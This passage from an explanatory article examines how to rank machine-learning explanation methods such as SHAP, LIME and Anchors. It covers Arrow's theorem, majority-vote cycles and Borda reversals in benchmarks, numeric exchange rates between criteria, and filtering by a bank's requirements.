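| Anchors | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the merged explanation to avoid the worst result on any metric. It usually did, but on another credit dataset, PAKDD2010, its average rank for faithfulness was the worst with the decision method EDAS and tied for worst with TOPSIS. SHAP was the most stable on all five datasets.

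The complexity column deserves little weight. The metric uses only the list of ranks, and three features without ties always get the ranks 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so explanations can differ in complexity only if some features tie. Anchors produces many ties because every feature outside its rule gets an importance of zero. Chatterjee and colleagues found that a weighted sum merges rankings better than a method based on pairwise majorities, but nearly all of its advantage came from the complexity metric.

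Merging also discards what made the explanations different. For the loan applicant with a stable job, low debt and a guarantor, the anchor "has a guarantor" becomes an importance of 0.5 for the guarantor and 0 for the rest, since half of all applicants have one. The merged ranking puts the guarantor first, but a reader can no longer tell that having a guarantor is enough. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the procedure takes as much computation as running SHAP several times.

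### Criteria as voters

Weights are hard to justify, so one might try to do without them by letting each criterion rank the methods and combining the rankings like votes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits every procedure of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it for people who choose between policies or candidates. With criteria as the voters and explanation methods as the candidates, the conditions are:

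- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure accepts any combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion decides every comparison on which it has a strict preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y.

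With at least three methods and two criteria, no procedure can satisfy all five.

Pairwise majority voting, which ranks X above Y if X beats Y on more criteria than Y beats X, can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM, a benchmark for language models, using scores for questions on formal logic. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by shortness of the answer. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two criteria to one. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

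Gordienko and colleagues searched groups of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Cycles are still the exception, since majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases when they tested many fixed sets of models and metrics. The rate was practically 100% with three accuracy metrics and 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

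### How a losing method can change the winner

The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates the independence condition. Suppose three criteria rank the methods in the order X, Y, Z, and two others rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Points from three criteria | Points from two criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| Z | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

Y wins by 7 points to 6. Y beats Z on all five criteria, so nobody who could use Y would choose Z. Yet removing Z reverses the result. Each criterion then gives one point to the better of X and Y, and X wins by 3 to 2. The order of X and Y on each criterion is the same as before, but Z had ranked between them on two criteria, which gave Y a lead of two points instead of one on each.

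Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, they started with 15 models and added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus dropped one place for speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place. As a result, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus in the overall ranking.

A researcher who compares explanation methods with a Borda count can therefore change the winner, even unintentionally, by including or leaving out a weak method. The Košice vote on credit does not have this problem, because SHAP scored 29 of a possible 30 points, which means it came first under nine decision methods and second under the tenth.

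### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's conditions are less compelling for criteria than for people. Letting one citizen decide everything would be unfair, but that objection doesn't apply to criteria. A bank can rank methods by fidelity and use cost only to break ties. This is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, and it avoids cycles. The practical drawback is that a difference of 0.001 in fidelity would outweigh any difference in cost.

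One can also give up unrestricted domain, because real criteria don't produce every combination of rankings. Suppose one can arrange the candidates in a line so that each criterion ranks one candidate highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of criteria, pairwise majority voting then always yields a ranking. EXPLAIN, KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values could form such a line, in that order. EXPLAIN ranks first on speed and exact values rank first on accuracy. KernelSHAP might rank first on accuracy within a one-minute limit, in which case it would win the vote.

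The theorem also assumes that the inputs are only rankings. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021), a paper on judging a student competition, points out that replacing rankings with numerical ratings avoids the difficulty. Using such ratings for criteria is realistic, provided that someone states an exchange rate between the criteria.

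For example, suppose X has a fidelity of 0.90 and takes 10 seconds, while Y has a fidelity of 0.80 and takes one second. If the bank considers each second as bad as losing 0.01 of fidelity, X scores 0.80 and Y scores 0.79. At 0.02 per second, X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.78, so Y ranks higher. At either rate, adding another method can't change the order of X and Y.

Automatic scaling loses this advantage. Many decision methods score the best candidate on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. With only X and Y, each scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so they tie. If we add a method with a fidelity of 0.50 that takes 10 seconds, Y's fidelity score rises to 0.75 and Y wins. If we instead add a method with a fidelity of 0.80 that takes 100 seconds, X's speed score rises to 0.91 and X wins. Neither added method is better than X or Y on either criterion. Susmaga and colleagues note that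 the original TOPSIS can suffer such reversals, and that fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents them. The chosen ends then set the exchange rate, so they need a justification too.

A final option is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unordered. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmarks for optimisation algorithms usually aim for a complete order despite Arrow's theorem. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one candidate beats every other by majority and, if none does, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. Of 80 OpenML datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single candidate that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set.

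This procedure also works for Sovrano and colleagues' three categories under Article 86. SHAP beats every other method on at least two of the three. Anchors loses two to one against each of SHAP, RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE, even though it came second in the published ranking.

### Requirements first or one score?

Sokol and Flach's fact sheets describe a method on five dimensions (functional requirements, operation, usability, safety and validation) but don't give it an overall score. The functional part is meant as a checklist for an engineer, who can reject a method that doesn't accept the model or takes too long. The other dimensions form a profile of each remaining method.

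Suppose our bank runs a tree ensemble on its own computers and must tell every rejected applicant why. Its requirements could rule out interpretation methods as follows.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Explains the ensemble that the bank already uses | A tree or rule list as the model |
| Gives reasons for each applicant | Partial dependence |
| Takes less than a second | Anchors, which took about two seconds in Bodria and colleagues' credit tests |
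| Returns the same reasons every time without a fixed random seed | LIME, and KernelSHAP when it samples |
| Doesn't change if the bank rearranges its trees without affecting any output | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |

Interventional TreeSHAP and a surrogate tree remain. TreeSHAP divides the ensemble's score exactly among the features but doesn't tell applicants what would change the decision. The surrogate gives a readable rule, but that rule will be wrong for applicants on whom it disagrees with the ensemble. The bank can weigh these differences without deciding how much weight to give translucency.

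Filtering also has drawbacks. A one-second limit excludes a method that takes 1.1 seconds, however good its explanations are, and a method that takes a hundredth of a second gets no advantage over one that just meets the limit. Strict requirements may also exclude every method, and the bank then has to decide which requirement to relax.

The best argument for a single score is that people who choose from a profile also make trade-offs but don't have to write them down. A published formula lets others see the weights and try different ones, which exposed the weaknesses in the Article 86 and credit rankings. Sovrano and colleagues also want to help small companies that lack the expertise to interpret a profile. And profiles become unmanageable with many candidates, such as the 113 methods in the Košice catalogue.

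Supporters of scores also filter methods first. Sovrano and colleagues exclude methods of the wrong scope before calculating anything, and the Košice researchers first select methods that suit the model and data. The disagreement is about the few methods that remain. For a single decision between two or three of them, a score adds little to the profile. A score is more useful to an organisation that makes the same choice many times, if it sets the weights itself and publishes the profile alongside the total.
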